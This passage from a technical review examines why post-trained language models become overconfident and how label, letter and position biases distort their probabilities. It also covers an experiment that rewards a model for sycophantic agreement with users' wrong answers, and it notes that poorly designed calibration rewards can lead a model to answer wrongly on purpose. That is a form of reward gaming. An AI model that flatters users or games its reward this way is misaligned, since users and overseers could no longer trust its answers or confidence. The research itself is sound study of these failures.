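Xiao, Li and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over several answers. In its simplest form, the new objective is the expected value of r(x,y) − log π(y|x). For two labels, its maximum is where

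$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=r_H-r_N$$

If 60% of raters prefer "hateful", the model then gives it a probability of exactly 60%, whatever probability it started with. In experiments with PPO, a version of this change reduced the KL divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT 1.3B.

Changing the penalty reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%, which is evidence that the penalty contributes to it. But the divergence measures how well a model reproduces preferences, not how often its labels are right. Reproducing preferences and labelling correctly are nearly the same when a post is ambiguous and the correct label depends on what most annotators would say, but they can differ greatly on an exam question, where 60% of raters may prefer a well-written wrong answer.

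Xiao, Hou and colleagues argue that collapse nevertheless carries over to multiple-choice exams. When a model trains on a pair of answers, it ends up giving the chosen one a larger share of the probability than the raters did:

$$\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi(y_c\mid x)+\pi(y_r\mid x)}>P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)$$

In their account, the model then does the same with pairs it has never seen and with the answer options A, B, C and D, so one letter gets nearly all the probability whether or not it is correct. As support, they report ECEs between 0.142 and 0.201 for four chat models they describe as aligned with DPO or RLHF.

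Those figures show that the models are overconfident, but not that preference collapse is the cause. A direct test would measure collapse on preference pairs and overconfidence on exam questions in the same models, then check whether the two rise together. Xiao, Hou and colleagues chose these four models partly because they were poorly calibrated, and left out the official chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which was reasonably well calibrated in their tests. An explanation based on collapse must also account for why that model was better calibrated, perhaps because its training used a stronger penalty or included less preference training.

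### Reward models that favour high confidence

A reward model could also cause overconfidence by giving higher scores to answers that express confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this with RewardBench, a dataset in which each prompt has a better, "chosen" answer and a worse, "rejected" one. They added an instruction to state a confidence from 0 to 10, then appended a confidence score to each answer. High confidence scores were random numbers from 7 to 10, and low ones were from 0 to 3.

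Given two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even if it was a rejected answer. When the rejected answer had a high score and the chosen answer had a low one, the reward models preferred the rejected answer much more often than they had without scores. The pattern appeared both in a reward model built for PPO and in a DPO-trained model used as a reward model.

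Leng and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. They trained the reward model further to prefer high confidence scores on chosen answers and low ones on rejected answers, and used it for PPO on an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. On grade-school maths problems, ECE was 6.4 points lower and accuracy 2.7 points higher than after ordinary PPO. As a control, they ran PPO with the same requests for a confidence score but with the original reward model. Calibration was worse than with the corrected reward model, so the improvement didn't come from the requests alone.

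The experiment shows that changing the reward model can change how much confidence a chat model states. It is less clear that the bias towards high confidence scores caused the overconfidence in the first place. In ordinary PPO, Leng and colleagues' prompts didn't ask for a confidence score, so the reward model had few scores to favour, yet stated confidence still became less well calibrated than it had been after SFT. The bias could explain this if the reward models also preferred confident wording in general, but the test with appended numbers doesn't establish that they did.

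The experiment also doesn't explain overconfidence in token probabilities, which don't affect a reward model's score. A bias towards confident text could raise the confidence scores a model writes in its answers without changing the probabilities it assigns to labels.

### Collapse under checkable answers

RLVR has no reward model to mislead, but its objective can still push probabilities towards certainty. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, state this as a proposition. With a reward R(y) of 1 for a correct response y and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is the total probability of the correct responses:

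$$J=\sum_{y:\,R(y)=1}\pi(y\mid x)$$

According to their proposition, unless the objective explicitly rewards variety, any model that maximises J puts all its probability on a single correct response.

Their proof shows only that putting all the probability on one correct response is optimal, not that it is the only optimal solution. If a maths problem has two correct solutions, a model that writes each half the time also has an expected reward of 1. The objective does push all the probability onto correct responses, so when a post has only one correct label, that label gets a probability of 100%.

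A model that is completely certain of correct answers in training becomes overconfident if it is just as certain when it gets new questions wrong. Ma and colleagues argue that a network's logits change smoothly with its input, so extreme confidence on a training question extends to similar questions, even though their correct answers can be different. For example, changing one word in a post can make it hateful. This argument is plausible, but it isn't part of what they prove.

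They also trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on maths problems. On AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They define confidence as the product of a response's token probabilities, but that product would be close to zero for a long solution, so these figures are probably per-token averages or cover only the final answer. The next table shows the averages over five maths benchmarks:

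| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |

Positive calibration error (PCE) covers only the confidence bins in which the model is overconfident. By the paper's formula, it is one part of the ECE and so can't be larger. The PCE values after GRPO do exceed the ECE, so Ma and colleagues probably averaged over the predictions in the overconfident bins instead of over all predictions.

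On that reading, GRPO clearly made the model's token probabilities more extreme, but whether it harmed calibration depends on the measure. In the bins where the model was overconfident, its confidence moved further from its accuracy, and it became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. But accuracy rose by more than 11 points, which reduced the overall calibration error. When the model stated its confidence in words, ECE and PCE both fell.

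Ma and colleagues offer a second theoretical result, a "gradient conflict". If a model is overconfident and its correct responses tend to have higher confidence, an update that raises accuracy also raises confidence, when better calibration would require lowering it. However, their derivation treats accuracy as fixed when it calculates the effect on calibration. The gain in accuracy can narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy faster than the extra confidence widens it, which would explain why ECE fell in their experiment.

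### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

If rewards for pleasing people cause overconfidence, exaggerating such a reward should make the effect easy to see. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tried to produce the effect by training a model to agree with users even when they are wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. Sahoo gave the model wrong answers to trivia questions and asked whether it agreed. The model earned a reward of 1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting the user and 0.2 for anything else, plus up to 0.5 for words such as "certainly" and "definitely".

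Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B on this reward with GRPO for 750 steps. A second copy went through SFT on correct answers to the same trivia questions, and a third had no extra training. The test was 1,000 MMLU questions from five subjects, with confidence read from the option letters:

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 |
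| SFT on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 |
| GRPO for sycophancy | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 |

The sycophantic model had the highest ECE, but only by 0.006 over the untrained copy and 0.005 over the SFT copy (the rounded figures suggest 0.004). To test whether chance could explain these differences, Sahoo repeatedly shuffled predictions between the two models in each comparison and recalculated the difference. Differences at least as large appeared in 38% of shuffles with the untrained copy and 41% with the SFT copy. The paper therefore provides no statistically significant evidence of harm to calibration, although its title refers to a collapse.

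The experiment doesn't rule out an effect either. Sahoo estimates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.006 would take 5,000 to 10,000 test questions, and each condition was run with only one random seed. The training may also have been too weak. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the user's wrong answer in two of three sampled prompts, so it rarely produced the agreement that GRPO was meant to reward. Sahoo trained only LoRA adapters, with a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. The copy without extra training, which Sahoo calls the base model, already followed instructions and was already overconfident. The result therefore gives little information about how rewarding agreement would affect a calibrated base model.

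### Why SFT can cause overconfidence without a reward

None of these reward-based explanations applies to models that became overconfident after SFT alone. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, argue that SFT makes a model's internal features more alike, and that the model then becomes less reliable on questions unlike its tuning data. These features are the numbers in the vector from which the model computes its next-token probabilities.

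The argument uses a theorem from earlier work by Oh and colleagues. It limits the error on new data, where error means the average squared distance between the model's predictions and those of an ideally calibrated model. In outline:

$$\text{error on new data}\;\le\;\text{error on tuning data}+\frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}}+\Delta+\text{sampling error}$$

Here d is the number of features, and Δ is the error of the model that does best on both kinds of data together. The term σ_min measures how far the features are from being redundant. It is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix after scaling each feature to a variance of 1. For two features with a correlation of ρ, σ_min equals 1 − |ρ|, so d/σ_min is 2.5 when ρ is 0.2 and 20 when ρ is 0.9. The limit on the error therefore becomes looser as the features become more strongly correlated.

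The limit can loosen without the error rising, and it is too loose to be informative anyway. With the features scaled this way, σ_min is at most 1, so the term is at least d, which is 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B. The squared distance between two probability distributions is never more than 2, so the inequality holds however similar the features become. Huang, Lu and Zeng also rely on earlier studies for the claim that fine-tuning makes features more alike, and report no measurements of it in the models whose calibration they tested. The later multilingual study by Huang, Lu and colleagues repeats the account more cautiously, as a hint about why SFT harms calibration.

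The other half of the account, that the test questions differ from the tuning data, is easier to defend and doesn't depend on the features. Nakkiran and colleagues' theorem links calibration on a dataset to the loss on the same dataset. SFT lowers the loss on its example answers, so it can leave the model calibrated on those and overconfident elsewhere. If the examples are so uniform that the model can predict 95% of their tokens correctly, 95% confidence is justified on them, but not on posts where the model is right 70% of the time.

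This would explain why tuning without any Yoruba data made models overconfident on Yoruba questions. It also fits some of Huang, Lu and Zeng's comparisons of tuning datasets. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.113 after training on Alpaca, 0.050 after Tülu 3 data and 0.038 after OpenHermes. Mistral 7B showed the same order. But Gemma 2 2B had an ECE of about 0.34 or 0.35 with all three, so the choice of data can't explain all of the miscalibration.

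Huang, Lu and Zeng also tested label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty in each example token. It lowered the ECE on MMLU for all nine combinations of model and dataset, so training towards full certainty probably contributes to overconfidence. But label smoothing penalises high confidence directly and would probably help whether or not the features had become more alike, so this result doesn't confirm the feature-based explanation.

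### Which explanations fit the results

Reward sharpening predicts higher confidence after DPO and RLVR, which matches the later stages of Tülu 3, but it can't explain the increase in confident errors that Tülu 3 already showed after SFT. A mismatch between tuning data and test questions can explain that increase. This explanation also predicts that SFT on correct labels for the task will improve calibration, as it did for Xie and colleagues and for Yaldiz and colleagues. A chat model that has gone through every stage could be overconfident for both reasons.

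Sharpening by a constant factor can't be the whole effect of preference training either. With two labels, it would leave the order of the confidences, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Yet Cox and colleagues found a lower AUROC in the chat version of Llama 2 7B than in its base version, and temperature scaling left a substantial error in all four models that Xiao, Hou and colleagues tested. Rewards that differ from the starting model's probabilities by varying amounts could produce both results, as could a change in which questions the model gets wrong.

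Experiments that changed the supposed cause support some of these explanations. Xie and colleagues compared training objectives, though their results are better evidence that cross-entropy can repair calibration than that rewards destroy it. The ten-epoch DPO experiment is closer to a test of sharpening, because it varied the amount of preference training. Leng and colleagues changed the reward model and improved the calibration of chat models' stated confidence, but Sahoo's sycophancy reward had no detectable effect.

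The account based on feature diversity has no comparable support, because nobody in these studies varied feature diversity and then measured calibration. The claim that preference collapse spreads to answer letters also lacks such support. Xiao, Li and colleagues showed that a different penalty reduces collapse, but they measured how closely the model matched the reward model's preferences, so their experiment doesn't show whether the new penalty would also make a model less overconfident about a label.

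## Does asking a chat model how sure it is give a better estimate?

If post-training distorts a chat model's label probabilities, an obvious alternative is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) made an early case for this. It tested chat models trained with RLHF, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and the science question set SciQ. The models' stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the probabilities they gave to their answers, often with about half the ECE. But Estienne and colleagues pointed out that the lower ECE came with a worse Brier score on one trivia dataset.

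### Asking about every option

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got a much less favourable result in 2026. They took the six pairs of base and chat models from their option-letter experiment on MMLU and asked for confidence explicitly, using P(True), stated percentages and phrases from "very low" to "very high". With the chat template, every chat model had a higher ECE than its base version on all three readouts. The averages over the six models were:

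| Version and prompt | P(True) | Stated percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Chat model, plain prompt | 0.272 | 0.548 | 0.453 |
| Chat model, answer in the assistant's message | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Chat model, answer in the user's message | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

This doesn't contradict the 2023 result. Tian and colleagues compared two readouts of the same chat model, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared chat models with base models using the same readout. Stated confidence could be the best readout for a chat model and still be worse than it was before post-training.

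The two studies also measured confidence in different answers. Tian and colleagues asked the model how confident it was in the answer it had given. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options in turn, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in any answer it is shown. If it gets 75% of questions right, its ECE on its own answers is 0.15. Across all four options, only 25% of the answers are right, so its ECE is 0.65. The real models were also overconfident across the four options. Their average confidences added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the readout, when they should add up to 100%.

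Asking about every option is the stricter test, because it shows whether a model can reject a wrong answer. A moderation team needs a model with that ability if it wants a probability for each label. If it only wants to know which of the model's labels to check, the 2023 design, which asks models about their own answers, is a better fit. Proskurina and colleagues also asked models about their own answers and found that post-training improved the stated estimates in most cases.

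The percentages in the table also differ somewhat from what a user would read in a chat window. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored each permitted reply by its log-probability, then subtracted its log-probability when the prompt contained no question. The subtraction was meant to correct for models' bias towards shorter labels, but it also lowers the scores of replies that a model tends to give whatever the question.

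### The assistant's answer and the user's answer

The last two rows of the table come from an experiment on whether a chat model gives an answer higher confidence when the answer appears to be its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each option once in the assistant's message, as though the model had already given it, and once in the user's message. Average confidence was higher in the assistant's message by 16 points with P(True), 18.1 with stated percentages, and 26.8 with phrases. The difference varied greatly between models. With stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 for Qwen3 30B.

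The difference also appeared in a closed model and on questions that were not multiple-choice. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, it was 8, 11 and 22 points on the three readouts. For the open models, the average difference was between 7.5 and 19.6 points on maths problems, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without answer options.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias" and propose reducing it without retraining by putting the model's answer in a user message before asking for its confidence. This closed about half the ECE gap between chat and base models with P(True), and about five sixths of it with stated percentages. When the models expressed confidence in phrases, the chat models became better calibrated than the base models.

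Calling the difference an ownership bias assumes that the model trusts its own answers too much, but the same difference would appear if it judged its own answers neutrally and distrusted the user's. People who give an answer and ask whether it is correct often have a reason to doubt it, and chat models may have learned this from conversations in their training data. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point out that sycophancy would instead raise the model's confidence in the user's answers. That argues against sycophancy as the explanation, but it doesn't show whether the model overtrusts its own answers or distrusts the user's.

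The plain prompt presents the answer without a speaker, and on all three readouts its ECE is closer to that of the assistant's message than to that of the user's. This may be because the models discount what users tell them, but the plain prompt also lacks the chat template, which could affect calibration in other ways. The prompts for percentages and phrases also differed in wording, asking about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. A clearer test would attribute the same answer to a third party, such as a textbook or another labeller.

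If the remedy works only because models are less confident in anything a user says, it would lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike. That would reduce ECE in an overconfident model but wouldn't help a moderator find the wrong labels. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report AUROC for this experiment. Their plots show lower confidence in both right and wrong answers when these are in the user's message, but the difference is clearest for a group of wrong answers. The models gave these up to 60% confidence when they came from the assistant and near zero when they came from the user, so the remedy may partly help separate wrong answers from right ones.

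### A few favourite numbers

Models also use very little of the scale when they state their confidence, and moving the answer doesn't address this. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on MMLU, grade-school maths and TruthfulQA. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 on 42% of the questions and was right on 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

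If Gemini behaved this way on 10,000 posts, it would output a confidence of 100 for about 6,800 of them, and about 1,400 of those labels would be wrong. The moderator's team couldn't set a stricter threshold, because 100 is the highest possible value.

Gemini's accuracy over all the questions was 78%, so a stated confidence of 100 hardly distinguished better answers from worse ones. Yet Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini's stated confidence. So many answers were tied at 100 that, on the pooled figures, the AUROC could not exceed about 0.6 even if the rest were perfectly ordered. Averaging over three datasets might explain part of the discrepancy, but the reported AUROC calls for caution.

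Smaller models' stated confidence can be more extreme. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), six of seven chat models stated at least 95% confidence on more than 87% of the trials with a usable reply. Offering ten verbal categories instead of numbers didn't help, and it disrupted the models' performance on the task.

Dai and Wang also tried different scales. When they raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60, the models still clustered near the top. A scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better than one from 0 to 100. They measured this with meta-d′, which compares how often right and wrong answers receive a confidence above a cut-off:

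$$\text{meta-}d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

H is the share of right answers above the cut-off, F is the share of wrong answers above it, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a z-score. Changing the scale raised meta-d′ from 1.84 to 1.92 for GPT-5.2 and from 1.42 to 1.52 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cut-offs, 0.9 and 0.95, are among the values the models give most often, so a small change in how often they give each value could move many answers across a cut-off. The gain may therefore be weak evidence of how well the models judge their answers.

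### Better calibration without better separation

Training can make stated confidence less exaggerated on average without making it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled replies to maths problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 0.5, and confidence was as concentrated on high values for wrong answers as for right ones. They then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibrated confidence statements. During training, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, and the model still stated a few confidence values most of the time.

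Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reward numbers the model actually states. Let π_i be the probability of stating confidence value i, u_i the expected reward for stating it, and J the average reward. The gradient for that value's logit η_i is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model chooses between stating 95% and 60%. If the penalty is the squared error, stating 60% gives a lower penalty on average. But if the model states 60% only 1% of the time, the training signal towards 60% is about 25 times weaker than if it stated each value half the time.

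The results for the finished models are less bleak than the training curves suggest. On eight maths benchmarks, the model trained with this reward had an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.72 before training. The supervised training on confidence targets that Wang, Luo and colleagues tested on its own is a clearer case of lower ECE without better separation. On eight benchmarks outside mathematics, ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.25, while AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. Badly designed rewards can also encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose and state a low confidence, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

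### What the stated number tracks

One reason for the weak separation may be that stated confidence partly measures something other than correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and state their confidence. In a separate step, the models saw their answers again and chose whether to show each one to a user or reply "I don't know". The first step did not mention the second.

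Four models answered multiple-choice questions from SimpleQA, a test of short facts, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, without reasoning first. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Stated confidence was usually better at predicting whether the model would later commit to its answer than whether the answer was right. The median difference was 0.13 AUROC when the model chose its confidence from ten categories and 0.20 when it gave a number. Token probabilities predicted both outcomes about equally well.

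That gap could arise even if stated confidence were only a rough estimate of correctness. If a model committed to every answer it rated above 80%, its rating would predict commitment perfectly but correctness imperfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. With the ten-category ratings, the remainder still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This is good evidence that the stated rating contains a component unrelated to whether the answer is right. The two self-assessments could share this component just because both come from asking the same model about the same answer, so "commitment" may be too specific a name for it.

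When Kumaran used all the measures together to predict correctness, the stated ratings added almost nothing to the token probabilities. This suggests that a team that can read token probabilities would gain little by also asking the model how sure it is.

### Do reasoning models state their confidence better?

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, so it has a chance to notice doubts before stating a confidence. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six such models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning models were better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Trivia questions provide the fairest test, because reasoning barely changes accuracy on them. Here are three of the pairs on NonambigQA, a set of factual questions with unambiguous answers:

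| Non-reasoning and reasoning model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, R1-Distill-Qwen | 51.7% to 49.1% | 0.297 to 0.195 | 0.720 to 0.749 |
| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | 64.0% to 57.0% | 0.246 to 0.209 | 0.643 to 0.721 |
| EXAONE 3.5, EXAONE Deep | 51.1% to 45.2% | 0.302 to 0.288 | 0.721 to 0.743 |

ECE fell in all three pairs even though accuracy also fell, so the reasoning models must have stated lower confidence. Yoon and colleagues attribute the better calibration to the reasoning itself, because calibration improved as the chain of thought went on and got worse when they removed steps such as considering alternatives. Their cleanest comparison would be Qwen3 32B with thinking mode on and off, since the weights are the same, but all 16 published figures for thinking mode are identical to those for QwQ, a different model, which suggests a copying error.

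*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also reports large improvements on reasoning tasks, but higher accuracy accounts for much of the fall in ECE. On competition maths, Qwen2.5 32B had an accuracy of 10% and an ECE of 0.752. After SFT on another model's reasoning, its accuracy was 66% and its ECE 0.240. If both versions were overconfident at every confidence level, average stated confidence would have risen from about 85% to 90%. Stated confidence did become better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with AUROC rising from 0.695 to 0.813.

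On SimpleQA, the same SFT raised ECE from 0.623 to 0.702. The original model declined to answer 2,492 questions across SimpleQA and a second factual test, while the reasoning version declined only 76. Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only on the questions each model attempted, so part of the increase could come from hard questions that the original model avoided, but a user would still see many more confident wrong answers.

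Reinforcement learning after this SFT has no consistent effect on stated confidence. In Zeng and colleagues' maths test, a version with further reinforcement learning had a lower ECE (0.183) despite lower accuracy (51%), so its average confidence must have dropped sharply. Wang, Luo and colleagues found a small change in the other direction when they trained Qwen3-8B with ordinary RLVR. Outside mathematics, the model's ECE rose from 0.47 to 0.52, while accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

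Reasoning models can be poorly calibrated even when they do better than non-reasoning models. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. More reasoning improved calibration when it raised accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and ECE fell by 5.5. But on questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, more reasoning raised ECE by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. ECE on such questions equals the average stated confidence, so these models stated more confidence in wrong answers when they reasoned longer.

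Mei and colleagues also gave the reasoning to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to look for flaws before stating a confidence. This resembles moving an answer out of the assistant's message. It improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude more overconfident, so it doesn't reliably improve calibration across models.

Even so, stated confidence may be the more practical measure for a reasoning model, because the label's token probability is measured after the reasoning has already produced an answer. In Kumaran's tests of reasoning models, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did in four of the seven cases where both were available. However, in 15 of 16 cases, stated confidence predicted whether the model would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct.

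## Which labels do tuned models favour whatever the text says?

A chat model can be overconfident about one label because it tends to favour that label whatever the text says. This tendency is called label bias. A model biased towards "hateful", for example, will choose that label too often, especially on posts that give little evidence either way. Accuracy can hide this bias. On a test with equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts, a model that answers "hateful" every time scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

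### Two scores for label bias

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, measure label bias with two scores. The relative standard deviation (RSD) compares the model's accuracy on different labels. With K labels, acc_k for the accuracy on texts whose true label is k, and acc for the overall accuracy, it is:

$$\text{RSD}=\frac{1}{\text{acc}}\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\text{acc}_k-\text{acc})^2}$$

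BiasScore uses the model's probabilities instead. Reif and Schwartz average the probability of each label over held-out texts, giving every true label equal weight, and measure how far these averages p̂ are from an even split:

$$\text{BiasScore}=\frac12\sum_{y}\Big|\hat p(y)-\frac1K\Big|$$

Half the sum of absolute differences is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

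The two scores can rank models differently. In this invented example, half the posts are hateful. Model A gives "hateful" 55% on every post, while model B is nearly certain of every label:

| Model | Accuracy on hateful posts | Accuracy on harmless posts | Average probability of "hateful" | RSD | BiasScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 55% | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| B | 90% | 70% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.10 |

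Reif and Schwartz found a similar split between base and tuned models. They tested both versions of five 2023 models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon families on 279 classification tasks. With zero or two examples in the prompt, RSD was about 0.9 for the base models and still 0.6 or more for the tuned ones. On a balanced task with two labels, an RSD of 0.9 could mean 95% accuracy on one label and 5% on the other, and 0.6 could mean 96% and 24%. Eight examples brought RSD down to about 0.4, and adding more hardly lowered it further. However, BiasScore was often higher after tuning.

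Higher confidence could explain the difference. If training raised model A's confidence from 55% to 95% on every post, its labels and RSD would stay the same, but its BiasScore would rise from 0.05 to 0.45. The fall in RSD may also overstate how much tuning helps on new tasks, because Llama 2's chat versions had trained on a collection that draws about a fifth of its examples from the same benchmark.

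### Newer models

Later results also show less bias in the labels that tuned models choose. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models on balanced datasets, with two examples in the prompt. It measured the total variation distance between the labels each model chose and an even split. For Llama 3.1 8B, tuning reduced this distance on all ten datasets. The distance fell from 0.410 to 0.131 on yes-or-no reading questions, but only from 0.333 to 0.305 on SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Because the measure counts chosen labels and ignores their probabilities, it can't show whether tuning still raises BiasScore.

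All 12 models leaned moderately towards "No" on yes-or-no questions. But in *Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms* (2025), chat models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often answered "Unknown" or "True". The favoured label seems to depend on which labels the prompt offers.

Further training can also add a bias. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) studied models trained to return probabilities over labels that the user supplies. One of them, Nimble-9B, differs from Qwen3.5-9B only by a LoRA adapter. On financial news, the adapter raised accuracy on positive sentences from 88% to 96% and on negative ones from 89% to 95%, but lowered it on neutral ones from 64% to 36%. Nimble-9B labelled 285 of the 565 neutral sentences positive, compared with 159 for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-9B can already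 follow instructions, so this comparison doesn't show what the first round of instruction tuning does to a base model.

### Option letters and positions

When the labels are options A to D, a model can favour a letter. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved every correct answer on MMLU to the same letter and measured accuracy again:

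| Model | Original order | All A | All B | All C | All D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon 40B | 51.8% | 46.3% | 45.2% | 64.8% | 47.9% |
| Falcon 40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

Instruction tuning left Falcon's ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, but the letter with the highest accuracy changed from C to D, and the accuracy gap between the best and worst letters grew from 20 to 31 points. Tuning doesn't reliably reduce this kind of bias, at least in a model from 2023.

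A model that favours A may be favouring the letter or the first option. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate these by shuffling the letters, so that B might label the first option, and by removing the letters. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the standard deviation of accuracy across the positions of the correct answer was 5.5 points with the letters in order, 5.1 with them shuffled and 1.0 without them. They conclude that the letters are a main cause of the preference. But removing the letters also changed the task, because the model had to write out the whole option. Telling the model that the options were in random order didn't help.

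A newer experiment suggests that the bias comes from position instead. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) gave models the options from a Ukrainian exam for judges but hid the questions. Replacing the letters with Cyrillic ones or digits hardly changed an aversion to the first option, so that aversion can't be mainly about the letter A. Other models preferred the first option, and Llama 3.1 8B chose A on 92% of the questions. That preference would give it 28.7% accuracy even if it ignored what the options said, which largely explains why its actual accuracy of 29.2% looks better than chance.

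Hiding the question removes most of the evidence, so a small preference can decide the answer. Something similar happens when a model is torn between two options. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks and found that reordering the options mostly changed answers where the top two had similar probabilities. They show that a common bias score combines how often this happens with how strongly the changed answers favour particular letters. If every option appears once in every position, then

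$$\text{SD of letter shares}=\text{flip rate}\times\text{positional skew}$$

The bias score is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order, and the skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares on those questions alone. Suppose 20% of questions flip, and the answers to them are 40% A, 30% B, 20% C and 10% D. The skew is 0.112, and multiplying it by the flip rate gives a bias score of 0.022. If a more accurate model flips on only 10% of questions, its bias score is half as large, even if it favours A just as strongly when it is unsure. Across the models and benchmarks, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95), so a chat model could score as less biased only because it is unsure less often.

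Two repairs affect different parts of this product. Zheng and colleagues estimate the model's preference for each letter by reordering the options on about 5% of the questions, then divide it out of the probabilities on the rest. According to Ok and colleagues, dividing out such a preference mainly lowers the skew. The other repair asks each question with the options in both orders and multiplies each option's two probabilities. This removed about a third of the flips, though partly because models gave the same wrong answer each time. It also treats the two runs as independent evidence, so with two labels, probabilities of 80% and 70% for "hateful" combine to 90%, which is a poor confidence estimate for an already overconfident model.

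Most of these results are based on the probabilities of the option letters, which *Look at the Text* found less robust than written answers in tuned models. The bias also seems smaller in the strongest recent models. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) had models choose among candidate answers to questions about videos. The excess of A answers was not significantly different from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and Meta's Muse, although some position bias remained.

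### Label words and label length

The choice of label words can create a bias even when the task stays the same. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) gave five models the same sentiment examples but replaced "positive" and "negative" with pairs such as "rich" and "poor". With eight examples in the prompt, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B answered "rich" on 99% of a balanced set of sentences. When the labels were "strong" and "weak", it answered "strong" on 59%, and all five models could do the task.

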